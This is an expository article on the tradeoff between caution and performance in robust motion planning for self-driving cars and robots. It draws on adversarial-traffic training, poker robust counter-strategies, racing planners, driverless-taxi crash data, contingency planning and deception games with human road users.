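| Score | Plan-R1, normal traffic | AWM planner, normal traffic | Plan-R1, attackers | AWM planner, attackers |
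|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 75.86 | 77.67 | 71.71 | 74.53 |
| Progress | 87.93 | 83.60 | 82.83 | 79.07 |
| Avoiding collisions | 89.15 | 93.38 | 88.24 | 91.54 |
| Comfort | 99.26 | 95.22 | 98.16 | 95.96 |

With normal traffic, the AWM planner's collision score was 4.23 points higher than Plan-R1's, but its progress and comfort scores were 4.33 and 4.04 points lower. Its overall score was still higher because nuPlan penalises collisions much more heavily than a modest loss of progress. A passenger or a transport company might weigh collisions and progress differently.

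"Normal" here refers to how the traffic behaves, but the scenes are difficult, so some of the extra caution may be sensible. Nie and colleagues don't report progress on Test14-random, so it is unclear whether the planner is also slower in ordinary scenes.

The normal-driving penalties were meant to prevent this loss, and they appeared to work in the setting where they applied. When the forecaster simulated ordinary traffic outside nuPlan's simulator, the planner's progress score rose from 0.943 to 0.958 after training. The loss appeared only in closed-loop driving, which the penalties could not protect because training did not measure it.

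The AWM planner kept most of its advantage over Plan-R1 when there were no attackers. Its overall score was 2.82 points higher with attackers and 1.81 points higher without them. It therefore seems to have partly learned to drive more carefully in difficult scenes, whether or not there are attackers.

The attackers lowered the scores of all seven planners in the test, from an average of 70.24 to 67.46, so they weren't only exploiting quirks of Plan-R1. But Plan-R1's score fell the most, and it was the planner they had trained against.

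## How much does protection cost in typical cases?

Nie and colleagues' planner had fewer collisions after adversarial training but made less progress, even when nobody was attacking it. To judge such an exchange, it helps to define the *cost of protection* as the expected cost of the guarded plan minus the expected cost of the unguarded one, when other agents behave as they really do. For the car that moves aside for the cyclist instead of keeping its course, this is

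(1 + 19p) − 100p = 1 − 81p

where p is the true probability of a veer. If cyclists veer in one encounter in a thousand, always moving aside costs 0.919 more per encounter than keeping course. Over 1,000 encounters, the car pays 1 in each of the 999 where nothing happens and saves 80 in the one where the cyclist veers.

If those figures are right, always moving aside is a mistake. It makes sense only if the true probability is higher than 0.001 or a collision is worse than listed in the table.

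### Doubtful probabilities and underpriced harm

The table's price for a collision is certainly open to question. If one unit of cost stands for one second of delay, hitting the cyclist is as bad as losing 100 seconds. Even a collision cost of 10,000 would equal less than three hours of delay. At that price, moving aside is better once

10,000p > 1 + 19p

which means p is above 1/9,981, or about one in ten thousand. A veer probability of 0.001 is ten times higher than that. Keeping course then has an expected cost of 10, against 1.02 for moving aside, so the precaution is clearly worthwhile.

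Doubts about the probability call for a different remedy from an underpriced collision. One designer might multiply the veer probability by 20, as CVaR does at a risk level of 0.95, while another multiplies the cost of a collision by 20. Both cars move aside when the forecast is 0.001. But suppose the forecast is 3%. The first car acts as if 60% of cyclists veered, so it stays behind. For the second car, keeping course now costs 60 on average, staying behind costs 10 and moving aside costs 1.57, so it still passes with more room. (This assumes that the cost of 20 for a veer after moving aside stands for hard braking and not for contact, so that it doesn't rise with the price of a collision.)

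The two kinds of caution also respond differently to evidence. At the table's collision cost, a car that is cautious only because it has little data can relax its caution after about 240 encounters without a veer. At a collision cost of 10,000, it would need about 29,900 such encounters. A designer who thinks collisions are worse than the cost function implies should therefore raise the collision cost, and use pessimistic forecasts only for real doubts about how other agents will behave.

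### A frontier of plans

Keeping course costs 0 in the typical case and 100 in the dangerous one, moving aside costs 1 and 20, and staying behind costs 10 and 10. Switching from any of these plans to another raises the cost in one of the two cases. Plans with this property form a *frontier*.

A car that tossed a coin to choose between keeping course and staying behind would be off the frontier, because its average costs would be 5 and 55, and moving aside costs less in both cases.

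Protection gets more expensive along the frontier. Moving aside adds 1 to the typical cost and saves 80 when the cyclist veers. Going on to stay behind him adds another 9 and saves only 10. These figures also give the break-even probabilities:

break-even = extra typical cost / (extra typical cost + saving in the dangerous case)

The result is 1/81 for moving aside and 9/19 for staying behind, as before.

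A planner that is off the frontier can become safer without performing worse in ordinary driving. This may be why Nie and colleagues could improve their planner in difficult scenes without lowering its scores in ordinary ones. Once a planner reaches the frontier, any further protection makes its ordinary driving worse.

### Exploiting an opponent without becoming an easy target

Researchers have traced such a frontier in poker. A player who has studied an opponent can exploit their habits, but this is risky if the opponent has changed. The safe alternative is a *Nash equilibrium* strategy. In two-player poker where the players alternate seats, this strategy doesn't lose on average against any opponent. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) describes a way to compute strategies between these two.

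Suppose the player has a model of an older poker program and expects the new version to play 75% of hands the same way. Johanson and colleagues turn this expectation into a modified game. At the start of each hand, a random draw that the player can't see decides whether the opponent must follow the model (probability m) or can play any strategy (probability 1 − m). The player's equilibrium strategy in this game is called a *restricted Nash response*. It is the best response to the model when m is 1 and an ordinary equilibrium strategy when m is 0.

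In the cyclist example, a cyclist who was free to do the most harm would always veer. The car would therefore use a veer probability of

m · p + (1 − m)

With p at 0.001, the car keeps course if m is above 98.9%, moves aside if m is between about 53% and 98.9%, and stays behind if m is lower. Zhao and Soatto's mixture of forecasts has the same form, with w in place of 1 − m, but their steered forecasts must stay plausible and respond to the car's plan.

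Johanson and colleagues prove that every restricted Nash response with m above 0 is on the frontier. They measure risk by *exploitability*, which is how much a strategy loses to the opponent best able to exploit it, compared with equilibrium play. Apart from a constant, the restricted Nash response maximises

m · (winnings against the model) − (1 − m) · (exploitability)

A restricted Nash response has the highest possible total, so any strategy that wins more against the model must be more exploitable. An earlier method limited exploitability directly, but it was too slow for games much larger than rock-paper-scissors. Johanson and colleagues could compute a restricted Nash response for a simplified version of poker in less than a day.

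### What the poker player gave up

The tests used two-player limit Texas Hold'em, with winnings measured in millibets (thousandths of the smaller bet) per hand. A player who always folds loses 750 millibets per hand. Johanson and colleagues modelled seven poker programs, generally from 5 million observed hands each. For each program, they computed a best response and a restricted Nash response with an exploitability close to 100 millibets per hand. They then played these strategies against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium program.

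The table shows results for four of the modelled programs. The last two columns give each strategy's worst result against any program it was not designed for.

| Program modelled | Near-equilibrium play | Restricted response | Best response | Worst result, restricted | Worst result, best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 93 | 582 | 2,170 | −45 | −701 |
| A80 | 41 | 293 | 1,048 | −29 | −557 |
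| PsOpti4 | 36 | 85 | 137 | −23 | −231 |
| S1399 | 68 | 112 | 118 | −24 | −109 |

The winnings given up for protection varied widely by opponent. The restricted response kept 95% of the best response's winnings against S1399 but only 28% against A80. A80 was a failed experiment with large weaknesses, and apparently a player couldn't exploit most of them without taking large risks.

The restricted responses won more than near-equilibrium play did against the programs they were designed for. Averaged over all eight opponents, however, the seven restricted responses won 56 millibets per hand, the same as the near-equilibrium program, while the best responses lost 63. A model of an opponent therefore helped only if the player was likely to meet that opponent or a similar one.

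The restricted responses were also less affected by small differences between opponents. S1239 and S1399 were nearly identical programs, but the best response to S1399 won only 75 against S1239, compared with 106 for the best response to S1239 itself. The restricted response to S1399 won 105 against S1239, compared with 111 for the restricted response to S1239.

### Why was the first protection cheap?

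When Johanson and colleagues varied m against two of the programs, they found that accepting slightly lower winnings against the model greatly reduced exploitability, but getting it close to zero required giving up much more of those winnings.

Part of this pattern is guaranteed, because a player can always toss a coin between two strategies at the start of a hand. The winnings against the model are then the average of the two, and the exploitability is no higher than the average. The frontier therefore can't fall below a straight line between any two of its points, so for each further reduction in exploitability of the same size, the player gives up at least as much in winnings as for the last.

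The frontier bends more sharply in some games than in others, and Johanson and colleagues don't test why it bent so much in poker. A likely reason is that a best response treats every part of its model as certain. For example, their model assumed that a program would call in any situation where they had never observed it, and a best response takes full advantage of this guess. Playing more safely in situations that are rare according to the model reduces winnings very little if the model is right, but can prevent heavy losses if it is wrong.

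Something similar may be true on the road. Leaving the cyclist another half metre has almost no downside when the next lane is empty, but it doesn't improve the score of a planner that optimises only for the typical case.

Exploitability is a harsher standard in traffic than in poker, because a poker opponent tries to win the player's money, while hardly any cyclist tries to swerve when it would do the most harm.

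### How bad can the exchange be?

In some games, protection is never cheap. Li, Handina and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs*, study a player who has a belief about how the opponent behaves but doesn't know whether to trust it. They compare the player's payoff with the best possible payoff against the opponent's true strategy, and define two quantities:

- *missed opportunity*, the largest shortfall when the belief is correct
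- *risk*, the largest shortfall when the belief may be wrong by any amount

One example is matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise. The safe strategy is to show heads half the time, at random, which gives an average payoff of zero against any opponent.

Suppose the player believes that the opponent always shows heads. It follows this belief with probability λ and otherwise plays the safe strategy. If the belief is correct, the average payoff is λ, when it could have been 1. If the opponent in fact always shows tails, the average payoff is −λ, when it could again have been 1. Therefore

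missed opportunity = 1 − λ, and risk = 1 + λ

The risk and the missed opportunity always add up to 2, so reducing the risk by 0.1 means missing 0.1 more opportunity. No strategy avoids this tradeoff. To miss at most 1 − λ, the player has to show heads often enough to win at least λ on average against an opponent who always shows heads. The same strategy then loses at least λ on average against an opponent who always shows tails.

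Li and colleagues extend this to other one-off games between two players. They assume that the opponent's true strategy belongs to a known set. Let μ be the largest expected payoff the player could gain or lose against any strategy in the set, and let ν be its best payoff against the toughest one. Let η be the largest difference between two strategies in the set, which is at most 2. A player who follows its belief with probability λ can then guarantee that

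missed opportunity ≤ (1 − λ) · (μ − ν)

risk ≤ (1 − λ) · (μ − ν) + λ · μ · η

In a fair game, where ν is zero, against an opponent who might use any strategy, the second line becomes (1 + λ) · μ. This is the matching-pennies result on a larger scale. Li and colleagues prove that nothing better is possible in at least one such game, but they don't claim that every game is so unfavourable.

The trade-off is much more favourable in the cyclist example. Suppose the engineers know that the veer probability is at most 10%, but the car's belief could be anything from 0 to 10%. A car that trusts its belief misses no opportunity. Its risk is 7.1, because it might keep course with an expected loss of 10 when moving aside would have had an expected loss of 2.9. A car that always moves aside has a missed opportunity of 1 and a risk of 1. It gives up 1 to remove 6.1 of risk, whereas the player in matching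 pennies has to give up 1 to remove 1. The car does better because moving aside is a reasonable choice whatever the cyclist does, while matching pennies has no such compromise.

Li and colleagues also give bounds for games that continue over many steps, where the players' actions change the situation. These bounds are too loose to guide a designer. For example, if each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, the shortfall can't exceed 20 times the largest reward for a single step, but the upper bound on risk is always more than 120 times that reward.

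### Preparing for a few things to go wrong

A car or robot usually has many agents around it, and in the worst case they all misbehave at once. Robust optimisation commonly sets a budget for how many may do so. The performance a plan gives up for this protection is called the *price of robustness*.

Suppose a delivery robot has to promise an arrival time. It crosses ten roads, and at each one it has a 10% chance of a 20-second wait, independently of the others. The table shows how much time the robot must add to its estimate to allow for a given number of waits.

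| Waits planned for | Added time | Probability of more waits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 65% |
| 1 | 20 s | 26% |
| 2 | 40 s | 7.0% |
| 3 | 60 s | 1.3% |
| 5 | 100 s | 0.015% |
| 10 | 200 s | 0 |

Allowing one extra minute cuts the probability of arriving late from 65% to 1.3%. Increasing the allowance from 100 to 200 seconds removes a risk of about one in 6,800. Full worst-case planning requires so much extra time here because it protects against ten unlikely events happening together.

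The figures depend on the waits being independent. If the crowd leaving a football match fills every crossing, all ten waits may occur at once, and a budget of three is no longer enough. Nie and colleagues' limit of two attackers per scene is also a budget of this kind and has the same weakness when dangers share a cause.

### Larger ambiguity sets in racing

Racing makes excessive caution easy to measure because a slow car loses. In *FormulaZero*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) built a planner for one-tenth-scale cars. They first had simulated cars race copies of themselves to produce a library of competitive driving styles. During a race, the planner estimates the probability that the opponent is using each style. It then scores each possible manoeuvre under the worst probabilities within an ambiguity set around that estimate. A size parameter controls how far those probabilities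 may differ from the estimate.

For each size, Sinha and colleagues simulated 400 two-lap races, 40 against each of ten opponents. They counted how often the cars were within half a second of colliding at their current speeds. The first two results in the table are for a planner that kept the same belief throughout the race, and the last column is for one that updated its belief as it watched the opponent.

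| Size of ambiguity set | Close calls | Races won, fixed belief | Races won, updated belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7.9% | 59.3% | 58.8% |
| 0.025 | 6.5% | 59.3% | 60.0% |
| 0.2 | 4.8% | 53.8% | 58.8% |
| 0.4 | 5.4% | 50.3% | 57.3% |
| 0.75 | 5.5% | 51.3% | 59.3% |
| 1.0 | 5.8% | 49.8% | 59.0% |

With a fixed belief, enlarging the set from 0.001 to 0.2 reduced close calls by about two fifths and lowered the win rate by 5.5 percentage points. Larger sets did not reduce close calls further, and the win rate fell to about half. The standard errors are up to 0.9 points for close calls and about 2.5 for wins, so the small rise in close calls after 0.2 may be due to chance. Sinha and colleagues fit a steadily falling curve to the close calls, but nearly all of the decrease occurs in the first three rows.

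The planner that updated its belief won just as often with a large set as with a small one. Sinha and colleagues conclude that this planner balances safety and performance, but they measured close calls only for the planner with a fixed belief. They also say that the car becomes more aggressive as it learns about its opponent, so it may have lost some of the protection.

Learning about an opponent also takes time. The simulated car needed about 15 seconds to identify the opponent's style, and the real car needed about four times as many observations. A car that passes a cyclist in two seconds has far less time to infer that he is unlikely to veer.

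Robustness can reduce performance less when the forecasts are wrong. Sinha and colleagues ran 180 races against each of two hand-programmed opponents that weren't in the library. With a fixed belief, enlarging the set from 0.001 to 1.0 lowered the win rate against one opponent from 63.3% to 48.3%. Against the other, the win rate rose from 49.4% to 57.2%, although a difference of that size could be due to chance.

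### What does a test count as a cost?

Races and poker hands have a clear winner. In driving research, the apparent cost of protection depends on which measures a test includes.

Displacement error is a poor measure of this cost because it measures how far a plan departs from what one human driver did. *PlanTRansformer* (Selzer and Flohr, 2026), for example, scores plans on recorded traffic by their distance from the human driver's path, the miss rate and a collision score, none of which measures delay. Suppose the human passed a cyclist at 10 metres per second, but the plan stays behind the cyclist at 5 metres per second. Over eight seconds, the plan's average error is 20 metres. If the human had also stayed behind the cyclist, the error would be zero, though the plan would be just as slow.

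Progress scores are better, but they usually cover only the car under test. If it gets stuck behind a cyclist and it and 20 other drivers lose 10 seconds each, the total delay is 210 seconds. That delay may disappear if everyone then stops at the same red light. Short simulated scenes rarely capture either effect.

Combining the measures into one score can also hide losses on some of them. Nie and colleagues' planner, for example, scored higher overall despite doing worse on progress and comfort.

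Caution can also cause collisions. Slowing down can bring a car to a crossing point at the same time as a pedestrian, and braking hard can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 m/s with a 12-metre gap, and the rear driver takes one second to respond and then brakes at up to 7 m/s². If the front car brakes at 3 m/s² because a cyclist might veer, the gap shrinks by less than 3 metres. If it brakes at 8 m/s², the rear driver would need a 17-metre gap to avoid hitting it, so the cars collide.

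Simulators can easily misjudge the risk that an automated car will be hit from behind when it brakes. If the surrounding traffic replays recorded movements, the driver behind doesn't react to the braking, so the test overstates the risk. If every simulated driver responds instantly, the test understates it. Zhao and Soatto's driving score counts only collisions that the automated car causes, so the car might brake for no reason, be hit from behind and still score well.

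Finally, the result depends on how many of the test scenes are dangerous. The break-even formula works for test scores too. When Nie and colleagues removed their penalties for worse ordinary driving, the planner gained 0.15 points in difficult scenes and lost 2.11 in ordinary ones. The change would therefore raise the average score only if more than

2.11 / (2.11 + 0.15) = 93%

of the scenes were difficult. A test made up entirely of dangerous scenes would favour it, although it would make the planner worse in almost any realistic mix.

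### Evidence from driverless taxis

If cautious planning made driverless taxis brake unexpectedly, they might be hit from behind more often. The available crash figures don't indicate a large problem of this kind, but they provide little information about what causes these collisions.

Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* reports on a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research organisation. The study covered nearly 50 million miles driven up to December 2024 by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Waymo's cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities and periods. They were involved in 91% fewer rear-end collisions and 81% fewer injury crashes.

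The overall rate is based on 64 Waymo crashes, and random variation alone gives a 95% range of roughly 1.0 to 1.6 crashes per million miles, still far below the human rate. The rear-end figure must be based on fewer crashes, and as reported it doesn't separate crashes where the taxi hit another vehicle from those where another vehicle hit the taxi. A car that almost never hits the vehicle ahead could have far fewer rear-end collisions in total even if its braking surprised the drivers behind it.

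A peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), divides crashes over 56.7 million miles into 11 types and compares them with police-reported crashes by human drivers. According to ScienceBlog, most other types showed reductions, but the rear-end results were more nuanced.

The choice of which crashes to count also matters. In Waymo's published data, 43% of the collisions it had to report, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed the car's speed by less than one mile per hour. Waymo considers it impossible to estimate a reliable human rate for such minor contacts, so including them would make a comparison with human drivers misleading. Its comparisons by crash type count crashes regardless of fault, which is useful here because a cautious car hit from behind is usually not at fault.

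None of these figures isolates the effect of planning for rare behaviour. A driverless taxi also differs from a human driver in its sensors, attention, speed and choice of roads, so its low crash rate doesn't show that its planner uses pessimistic forecasts, or that such forecasts would make another car safer.

Crash records also leave out most of the drawbacks of protection, such as how long a taxi waited behind a cyclist, how often it stopped for a pedestrian who had no intention of crossing, and how many drivers it held up. There is little public evidence on these drawbacks or on what happens when a company makes its cars more assertive. Comparing the cars before and after such a change would be more informative than comparing them with human drivers, provided the cars kept the same sensors and routes. The evidence would be stronger still if the company gave the new software to a randomly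 chosen half of its fleet and recorded delays, hard braking and rear-end collisions for both halves over the same weeks.

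## What changes when agents watch, adapt or deceive?

Every plan in the cyclist table fixes the car's actions before the car sees what the cyclist does. A real car keeps watching, so it can postpone part of the decision. This can reduce the drawbacks of protection, because the car takes disruptive precautions only when it has seen a reason for them.

### Committing to a first step only

In *contingency planning*, the car commits to a short first step and plans a separate continuation for each thing it might observe. Suppose the car slows briefly behind the cyclist, at a cost of 0.3, and looks for a warning sign such as a glance over his shoulder. The sign comes before 90% of veers and also appears in 2% of encounters where he stays in his lane. If the car sees the sign, it stays behind him. Otherwise, it keeps its course.

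cost if he stays in lane = 0.3 + 0.02 · 10 = 0.5

cost if he veers = 0.3 + 0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · 100 = 19.3

Moving aside has costs of 1 and 20 in the same two cases, so the contingency plan is better whatever the cyclist does. The contingency plan has the lowest expected cost of the four plans if the probability that the cyclist veers is between about 0.6% and 50%.

If 2% of cyclists veer, the probability of a veer rises to 48% when the car sees the sign and falls to 0.2% when it doesn't. Moving aside is the best of the original plans only when the probability is between 1.2% and 47%. Both new probabilities are outside that range, so after the first step the car no longer needs the compromise of moving aside.

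The advantage depends on a reliable sign. If the sign came before only 89% of veers, the cost when the cyclist veers would be 20.2, and moving aside would be slightly better. With more than 7% false alarms, moving aside would be better when the cyclist stays in his lane.

### How long should the first step last?

The car must also be able to tell the cases apart by the time its plan branches. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, gives the rule that two branches may differ only from the first moment the planner can distinguish them. It is difficult to know in advance when that moment will be.

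Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, calculate it for a car turning left at a junction without traffic lights. An oncoming driver will either go straight on or turn left. The planner minimises

cost of the shared first step + Σ b(g) · (cost of the continuation for goal g)

where b(g) is the car's belief that the driver has goal g. The first step has to avoid a collision with either path, while each continuation has to avoid only one.

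To find a safe branching time, Bajcsy and colleagues model the driver's position and the car's belief about the driver's goal as one system, in which each of the driver's actions changes both. For each of the two possible goals, they compute how long a driver with that goal could keep the car less than 90% sure of it, using only actions that are reasonably likely given the goal. The car branches after the longer of the two times. In simulation, they compared this with branching after a third of a second and with never branching.

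| Planner | Car's initial belief | Distance left to the car's goal | Smallest gap between the cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards against both goals throughout | – | 6.88 m | 0.73 m |
| Branches after 0.33 s | Correct | 5.13 m | 0.19 m |
| Branches after 0.33 s | Undecided | 6.10 m | −0.76 m |
| Branches after 0.33 s | Incorrect | 5.13 m | −1.55 m |
| Branches at the calculated time | Correct | 2.33 m | 0.58 m |
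| Branches at the calculated time | Undecided | 3.42 m | 0.55 m |
| Branches at the calculated time | Incorrect | 5.25 m | 0.54 m |

A negative gap means that the cars overlapped. When the car branched too early, it had to pick a continuation while still unsure, and by then it sometimes could not avoid both paths. Waiting for the calculated time kept the average gap above half a metre and still brought the car closer to its goal than constant caution did. But the standard deviations are larger than the averages, so the averages don't rule out collisions in individual runs.

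### Learned contingency planners

At a left turn across oncoming traffic, a planner that must fix its whole path in advance will wait outside the junction, because no fixed path across is certain to be safe. *Contingencies from Observations* (Rhinehart, He and colleagues, 2021) describes a better plan, in which the car edges into the junction, checks whether the oncoming driver yields, and then turns or waits.

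An *active* contingency planner accounts for how the car's own actions affect the other driver, so it can plan to edge forward to find out what that driver will do. A *passive* contingency planner also branches on what it observes, but it can't plan to do this because its forecast of the other driver doesn't depend on the car's actions. A planner that makes the opposite mistake assumes it controls everyone's choices, so it pulls out and relies on the other driver to stop.

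Rhinehart and colleagues' planner uses a learned model that generates everyone's movements one step at a time. Each agent's next position depends on what everyone has done so far and on a new random number. The planner chooses the car's numbers and leaves the other drivers' random. The same numbers can make the car turn if the oncoming driver slows and wait if he doesn't, so they determine how the car reacts rather than fixing its path. The planner searches for numbers that bring the car to its goal through behaviour that is likely under the model, averaged over what the others might do. Because the car can react at every step, the planner doesn't have to choose a time for the plan to branch.

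In the driving simulator CARLA, Rhinehart and colleagues found that planners without contingencies failed the test tasks and that their contingency planner did significantly better. They designed the tasks to require contingencies, so the results don't show how much the method would help on ordinary roads. They also trained their model by maximum likelihood, so, like other models trained this way, it is weak at predicting rare behaviour.

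*CoPlanner* (Zhong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model for a similar purpose. The planner first generates several short trajectory segments for the car and everyone around it, and drops those that fail basic checks. If every segment fails, the car makes an emergency stop. For each segment that passes, the model generates several longer futures that begin with it. Zhong and colleagues report better safety and comfort than earlier planners in two sets of nuPlan scenes, whether or not the traffic reacts to the car.

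However, their scoring formula chooses one complete path for the car and averages its cost over all the generated futures. It doesn't account for the car's ability to change its path when it plans again a moment later, which can lower the expected cost a lot. If cyclists veer in 2% of encounters, the best single plan in the original table has an expected cost of 1.38. If the car could wait, at no added cost, until it knew for certain what the cyclist would do, it would keep course in 98% of encounters and stay behind in the rest, for an average cost of 0.2.

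### Widening the forecast when a person stops fitting the model

A planner can also save its caution for people who are behaving strangely. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, do this with a common model of human choice, in which the probability of an action u is proportional to

e^(β · Q(u))

Q(u) measures how well action u serves the person's presumed goal. When β is large, the model assigns nearly all the probability to her best action, and when β is zero, it assigns every action the same probability. Researchers usually treat β as a measure of the person's rationality. Fisac and colleagues instead treat it as the robot's confidence in its model of her, and the robot updates β after each of her movements.

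For example, suppose a person can step straight towards her goal (Q = 0) or sideways (Q = −1), and the robot assigns a 90% chance to β being 5 and a 10% chance to it being 0. The robot then forecasts about a 6% chance of a sideways step. If she does step sideways, the probability that β is 0 rises to 89%, because a sideways step is 75 times as likely if β is 0 as if it is 5. The forecast chance of another sideways step rises to 45%, so the robot gives her more room, without needing to know why she stepped aside.

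Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in a simulation with a small flying robot, which accepted plans with an estimated collision probability of up to 1%. They compared their method, which adapts the robot's confidence in its model of people, with robots whose confidence stayed high or stayed low. When people walked straight to a goal that was in the model, all three did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that wasn't in the model, the adaptive robot usually kept further away from them and arrived sooner than either of the others. When people headed for a goal that wasn't in the model, it kept about the same distance as the others but was several seconds faster.

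These results are encouraging because the extra safety did not slow the robot down. But the people in the recordings couldn't react to the robot, and their odd behaviour lasted long enough for it to notice. A sudden swerve may be over too quickly. Bajcsy and colleagues calculated the shortest time in which a robot of this kind could become 90% sure that its model was wrong about a pedestrian in a bookshop. A robot that started undecided needed 0.9 to 2.7 seconds, depending on where she was, and one that started with more trust in its model needed longer. The times were longest in cramped corners, where every step she could take was consistent with her presumed goal. The simulated robot observed her only about twice a second, so 0.9 to 2.7 seconds corresponds to two to six observations, and a faster sensor might shorten these times.

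### Assuming the worst only at the critical moment

Lo, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Motion Planning in Human Workspaces*, limit caution to a particular moment instead of a particular person. They argue that a robot crossing someone's path can usually correct early misjudgements, and that only the last step before a possible collision is irreversible. Their planner therefore maximises

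(average reward before the last step, under ordinary forecasts) + (lowest possible value of the last step)

The planner simulates sequences of robot actions against ordinary forecasts and drops any sequence in which a pedestrian could cause a collision by changing velocity within a set limit. The robot can always slow to 0.3 metres per second, and Lo and colleagues expect people to avoid it easily at that speed.

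The planner was tested against three kinds of simulated pedestrian, based partly on how people had reacted to a real robot in a public atrium. Some cooperated, some kept well away, and others pushed in front. The planner's ordinary forecasts assumed that everyone cooperated. In 20 trials, the robot had to cross the paths of three pedestrians at once.

| Planner | Average delay | Trials where the initial plan included slowing down | Trials where the robot slowed down |
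|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case at every step | 4.95 s | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary forecasts with a last-moment safety check | 3.35 s | 30% | 100% |
| Worst case at the last step only | 3.22 s | 85% | 100% |

Limiting the worst case to the last step reduced the delay by 35% compared with full worst-case planning. The comparison with the simple safety check is less clear, because the 0.13-second difference is small relative to the spread of more than 0.6 seconds between trials. The main advantage over the safety check is that the robot had planned for its slow-downs. Lo and colleagues say the method prevented 55% of unanticipated slow-downs, but the table shows a drop of 55 percentage points, from 70% of trials to 15%.

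None of the three planners had a collision, whereas a planner with ordinary forecasts and no safety check would have collided in 70% of the trials. Twenty trials without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%. Collisions also counted only if the robot was moving faster than 0.3 metres per second. Lo and colleagues say the method isn't meant for pedestrians who try to cause a collision, since such a person could start manoeuvring well before the last step.

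### When the robot's plan changes what people do

Fisac and colleagues assume that people don't react to the robot. Trautman and Krause showed how much worse a robot does in a crowd if it ignores people's willingness to make room. But reactions can also make things worse. A driver who sees an automated car hesitate may decide to go first. A forecast can therefore become inaccurate when the car changes its plan because of it.

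Binny calls this *endogenous distribution shift*. To see how it affects conformal margins, suppose again that cyclists ride further out when cars give them more room, and that the margin the car needs, in metres, is

needed margin = 1 + 0.5 · (margin the car keeps)

A car starts with a margin of 1 metre, but new recordings show that it needs 1.5. At 1.5 metres it needs 1.75, and then 1.875. The margin settles at 2 metres because each adjustment is half as large as the one before, a property known as *contraction*. If cyclists moved out by more than a metre for every extra metre of margin, it would never settle.

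Every margin on the way to 2 metres is too small, however. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* points out this limitation in methods that recalibrate repeatedly, as Binny's does: they guarantee that the process converges, not that the car is safe after each update. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues avoid the problem by adding an allowance for people's reactions before the car changes its driving. In the cyclist example, a car that keeps 1 metre and has measured a need for 1.5 would require

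new margin ≥ 1.5 + 0.5 · (new margin − 1)

which gives 2 metres straight away. The allowance requires a known limit on how strongly people react. If the designer could be sure only that cyclists move out by at most 0.8 metres per metre, the new margin would have to be 3.5 metres. With a limit of 1 or more, no finite margin would be enough.

Prashar (2024), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents*, a master's thesis, corrects the margin while the car is driving:

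1. The planner compares each nearby vehicle's movements with the forecast errors in the calibration data. As long as the errors look normal, it keeps the ordinary margin.
2. If a vehicle's behaviour is an outlier, the planner estimates how far its behaviour may have shifted because of the interaction with the car.
3. It treats that estimate as a limit on KL divergence and widens the margin to cover the worst distribution within the limit.

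The third step can require a much wider margin even for a small shift. If the new distribution of errors may diverge from the old one by about 0.02 nats, the car needs the margin that covered 95% of the old errors in order to cover 90% of the new ones. For 0.084 nats, it needs the 98% margin. (These figures ignore the small correction for a limited number of samples.)

Prashar reports that the method improved safety and reduced unnecessary caution in a traffic simulator. The guarantee depends on the true shift staying within the estimated limit, which is hard to check because nobody can observe how the other driver would have behaved if the car had driven differently. A KL limit of this kind also excludes reactions that the calibration drivers never showed.

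### An agent that hides what it is about to do

The methods so far treat people's movements as honest evidence of what they will do next. A cyclist who wanted to cause a collision could veer without giving the warning sign, and the contingency plan would then have a cost of 100.3, five times that of moving aside. If 2% of cyclists veer, moving aside becomes the better plan once about 31% of those who veer hide the sign. A cyclist could also give the sign without veering, to delay the car.

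*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes this possibility in its safety analysis. In its main example, a car approaches someone crossing the road who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. The pedestrian can move across the road at up to 2 metres per second in either direction, and the rider at up to 8 in one direction. The car updates its belief about which one it faces as it watches.

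A conventional safety analysis keeps that belief fixed. It asks whether the car can avoid a collision given what the car knows now, and ignores anything the car will learn in the next few seconds. Hu and colleagues analyse a joint state z, made up of the physical positions and speeds together with the car's belief. Every move by the other person changes both parts. They compute a value V for each state:

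V(z) = min { g(z), max { ℓ(z), max over the car's actions of min over the person's actions of V(next z) } }

The function g is negative if the car has crashed or left the road, and ℓ is zero or more once the car has reached its target. If V(z) is zero or more, the car can reach the target safely whichever allowed actions the person takes. If the person could keep the car uncertain until it was too late to avoid a collision, V(z) is negative, so the car avoids that state. The car may also act to force the person to reveal more.

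The analysis assumes that the person may take any action open to a type to which the car assigns a probability of at least ε. For example, suppose that the car starts out considering a pedestrian and a rider equally likely, and that each step the person takes is three times as likely from a pedestrian as from a rider. The probability of a rider falls to 25% after one step and 10% after two. With a threshold of 20%, the car stops guarding against Segway speeds after the second step, but it starts again as soon as the probability climbs back to 20%.

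Hu and colleagues call this assumption the *inference hypothesis*. It excludes the most dangerous deception from the analysis, in which a rider imitates a pedestrian perfectly and then suddenly accelerates, because that acceleration is treated as impossible. The game does cover someone who stays ambiguous, for instance by alternating between the two kinds of movement. When the person did this in one simulated run, the car steered left, which induced him to make a move that showed he was a pedestrian, and then it passed safely in front of him.

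### What the deception game achieved

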